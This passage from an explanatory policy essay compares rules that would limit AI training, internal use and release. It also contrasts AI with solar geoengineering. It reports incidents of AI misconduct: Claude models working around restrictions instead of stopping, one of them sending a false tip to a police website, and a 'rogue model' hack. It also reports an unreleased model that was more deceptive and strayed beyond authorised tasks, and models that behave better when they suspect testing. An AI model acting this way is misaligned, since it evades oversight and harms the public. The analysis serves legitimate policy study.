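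Later the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a way to preserve human control while continuing to build smarter AI. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's reason for limiting even well-behaved models: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

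They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Here N is the number of words in a test passage, and each p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. In practice, models predict tokens, which can be parts of words. If a model gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two words, its perplexity would be 4, as if it had chosen among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

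Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or running experiments without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

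The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a related objection to any rule aimed at individual models. Capabilities increasingly come from the software around a model and the computing power used to run it, so a company could comply with a training limit and then build a more dangerous system from the same weights.

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses OpenAI's plan as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That criticism would be fair if companies could raise each limit whenever they approached it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes the irony of this warning coming from the head of one of the biggest AI laboratories.

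Some lawmakers would start by gathering information. According to Rep. George Whitesides's office, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems develop later models on their own. The bill responds to a July statement by more than 1,300 AI company employees, who asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The table shows which steps the main rules and proposals would limit, and their status on 5 December 2026. A dash means published descriptions mention no limit at that step.

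| Rule or proposal | Training | Internal use | Release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notification for the largest models | Largely exempt if purely internal | Safety duties | In force; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| US access arrangement | – | – | Government review beforehand | In use, officially voluntary |
| MONITOR Act | – | – | Approval required | Introduced; not law |
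| 2023 pause letter | Six-month pause | – | – | Companies did not comply |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause on advanced development | Superintelligence banned | Superintelligence banned | Introduced; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Limits on growth or inputs | Testing beforehand | Testing and power to block | Discussion draft |
| Amodei's plan | Power to block | Power to block; waiting period | Power to block | Proposal; Anthropic has adopted some steps |
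| Altman and Brockman's limits | Limit on capability | – | – | Proposal to other companies |

### Incidents during testing and internal use

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, is good evidence that a release rule would miss some harm. Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

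In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, Fortune and The Business Times reported. The site marked it as spam. The police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the incident. The harm was small, and no secret model had escaped, since Haiku 4.5 was already available to the public. But the incident happened during Anthropic's own work, and a more capable model could do much more damage with the same access.

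Also in July, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, which followed a hack by a "rogue model". In September, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the Senate that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The coalition asked for independent examination before both internal and external deployment.

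OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for release rules. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had cancelled the model's planned October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in tests of alignment, or how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The tests found these problems before any customer could use the model, and OpenAI acted on them. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

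However, OpenAI still had GPT-6.1 Astra after cancelling the release, and a release rule would not have limited OpenAI's internal use of it. OpenAI also made the decision itself. A company with less money or stronger competition might have interpreted the same results more generously, which is a reason to give the decision to a regulator.

Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published on 24 November, suggests the problem is much larger than one model. Many employees reportedly no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought they could fix this, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use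 only.

The article describes employees' beliefs rather than published test results, so it cannot show how dangerous the models are. But Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If a law made release slow and expensive without restricting internal use, companies would have more reason to keep their most capable models internal, and outsiders would learn less about them.

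### Stolen models and automated successors

A thief who copies a model's weights can skip every remaining step before release. The company still has the original, so it may not notice the theft. The thief can run the model without monitoring, retrain it to ignore its safeguards or publish it. A release rule does nothing to prevent this unless it also requires good security from the start of training.

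Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights and improve alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. According to Parekh, Anthropic has also restricted which computers can hold its most sensitive models and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

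Unreleased models can also help build their successors. Parekh describes three stages of this. In the first, people design experiments and write code with some help from AI. In the second, AI does most of the work while people supervise. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its successor without people. Parekh places the industry in the second stage.

Suppose a company trains model A and keeps it internal. Model A writes code and runs experiments that help produce model B, which helps produce model C. If the company releases only C, a regulator that tests models before release never examines A or B. By the time it examines C, people may understand little of how C came about. A fault in A, such as a tendency to hide mistakes, could have affected the training of both later models.

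Amodei's proposed waiting period would slow this process. Parekh reports that Amodei suggests the law require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14 days. During the waiting period, staff can use the new model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable.

A waiting period would slow progress more if new models arrived faster. Suppose, for illustration, that a company needs 120 days to build each generation and cannot start on the next until the wait is over. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12 per cent, and a 60- to 90-day wait by 50 to 75 per cent. If AI had cut the cycle to 30 days, even a 14-day wait would lengthen it by nearly half. These are upper limits, because the company could keep working with its previous model during the wait.

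A two-week wait may be long enough to run a set of tests but too short to fix a serious fault, so someone needs the power to extend it. Amodei's plan would give government that power, but Anthropic's current policy leaves it with the company. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

### The case for regulating release

One argument for regulating release instead of training is that nobody can fully test a model before it exists. Developers can predict some results. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used smaller models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, to forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text, but found some specific abilities hard to predict. A regulator deciding whether to allow a training run would therefore know roughly how capable the model would be, but not whether it would deceive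 its users. OpenAI learned about GPT-6.1 Astra's faults by testing the model.

Safety researchers also need capable models to study. A method for detecting deception may work on a weak model whose lies are easy to spot but fail on a stronger one. If training stopped, researchers could still learn a lot from existing models, and safety research might catch up with those models' capabilities. But researchers could not confirm that their methods would work on the next generation until somebody trained it.

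Training limits also need a workable measure. Governments can measure computing power fairly easily, but better methods produce more capable models from the same amount of it, so a fixed limit would gradually allow more dangerous models. Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. Perplexity has the problems Kaplan described. Release is much easier to identify, since a company either gives outsiders access or does not.

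International competition strengthens the case for limiting release rather than training. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks that only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A long pause in one country could let a less careful developer take the lead. Amodei would reduce that danger with tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. A release rule slows a company less than a pause does because the company can keep improving its models while it waits for approval, though this continued development is also the rule's main weakness.

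These arguments best support training a model in order to test it. They do not justify letting a company connect an untested model to the internet or use it immediately to build a successor. A government could accept all these arguments and still require tests before internal use, as the SAFE AI Act would. It could also limit training and tighten those limits only when tests on earlier models find serious problems.

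Tests can miss dangerous behaviour because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in ordinary use. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes said it suspected it was being tested. A release rule that relied on a few weeks of testing could therefore allow the release of a model that later proved dangerous.

### How far the comparison with geoengineering holds

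Barring only deployment or release lets capability grow in both solar geoengineering and AI. Engineers could improve aircraft and particles under a deployment moratorium, and AI companies can train stronger models while a regulator controls release. Investors and staff then have more to lose if the government refuses permission. People can also avoid either kind of rule by giving an activity a harmless label. A state could call the start of a deployment an experiment, and a company could describe months of work by an unreleased model as testing.

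A trained AI model is already a working system, so testers can give it thousands of dangerous requests and see what it does before any customer uses it. By contrast, researchers would learn little from a small aerosol release about how the same particles would affect the monsoon at planetary scale. Governments that allow development but bar use can therefore expect to learn more about AI than about solar geoengineering before they have to decide whether to permit use. In this respect, the case for regulating only the last step is stronger for AI.

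The difference is smaller for effects on society. Tests cannot show how millions of people will depend on a model or what will happen to their jobs. Those effects, like a changed monsoon, appear only with widespread use. Companies can release a model gradually and withdraw it if something goes wrong, whereas suddenly stopping a large geoengineering programme would cause termination shock. But a company cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights.

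A trained model works before it is released, so it can also do harm while it is still inside the company. AI models already help to build their successors, and someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough computers to run it. Silica in Stardust's laboratory cannot cool the planet, and someone who stole the recipe would still need a fleet of aircraft and years of flights. A ban on geoengineering deployment would therefore give governments years to notice preparations and respond. With AI, much of the danger may come before release, when a rule limiting only release would not apply.

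The two fields also differ in how easily limits could be enforced. Indoor geoengineering research is cheap and easy to hide, while satellites could detect a deployment large enough to affect the climate. Frontier AI training needs huge data centres full of specialised chips, which governments can find even if they cannot easily tell what the chips are doing. Internal use is harder to observe, because the same data centres can serve customers and automate research on the next model. To limit internal use, a regulator would need evaluators inside the company, as both Amodei and the SAFE AI Act propose.
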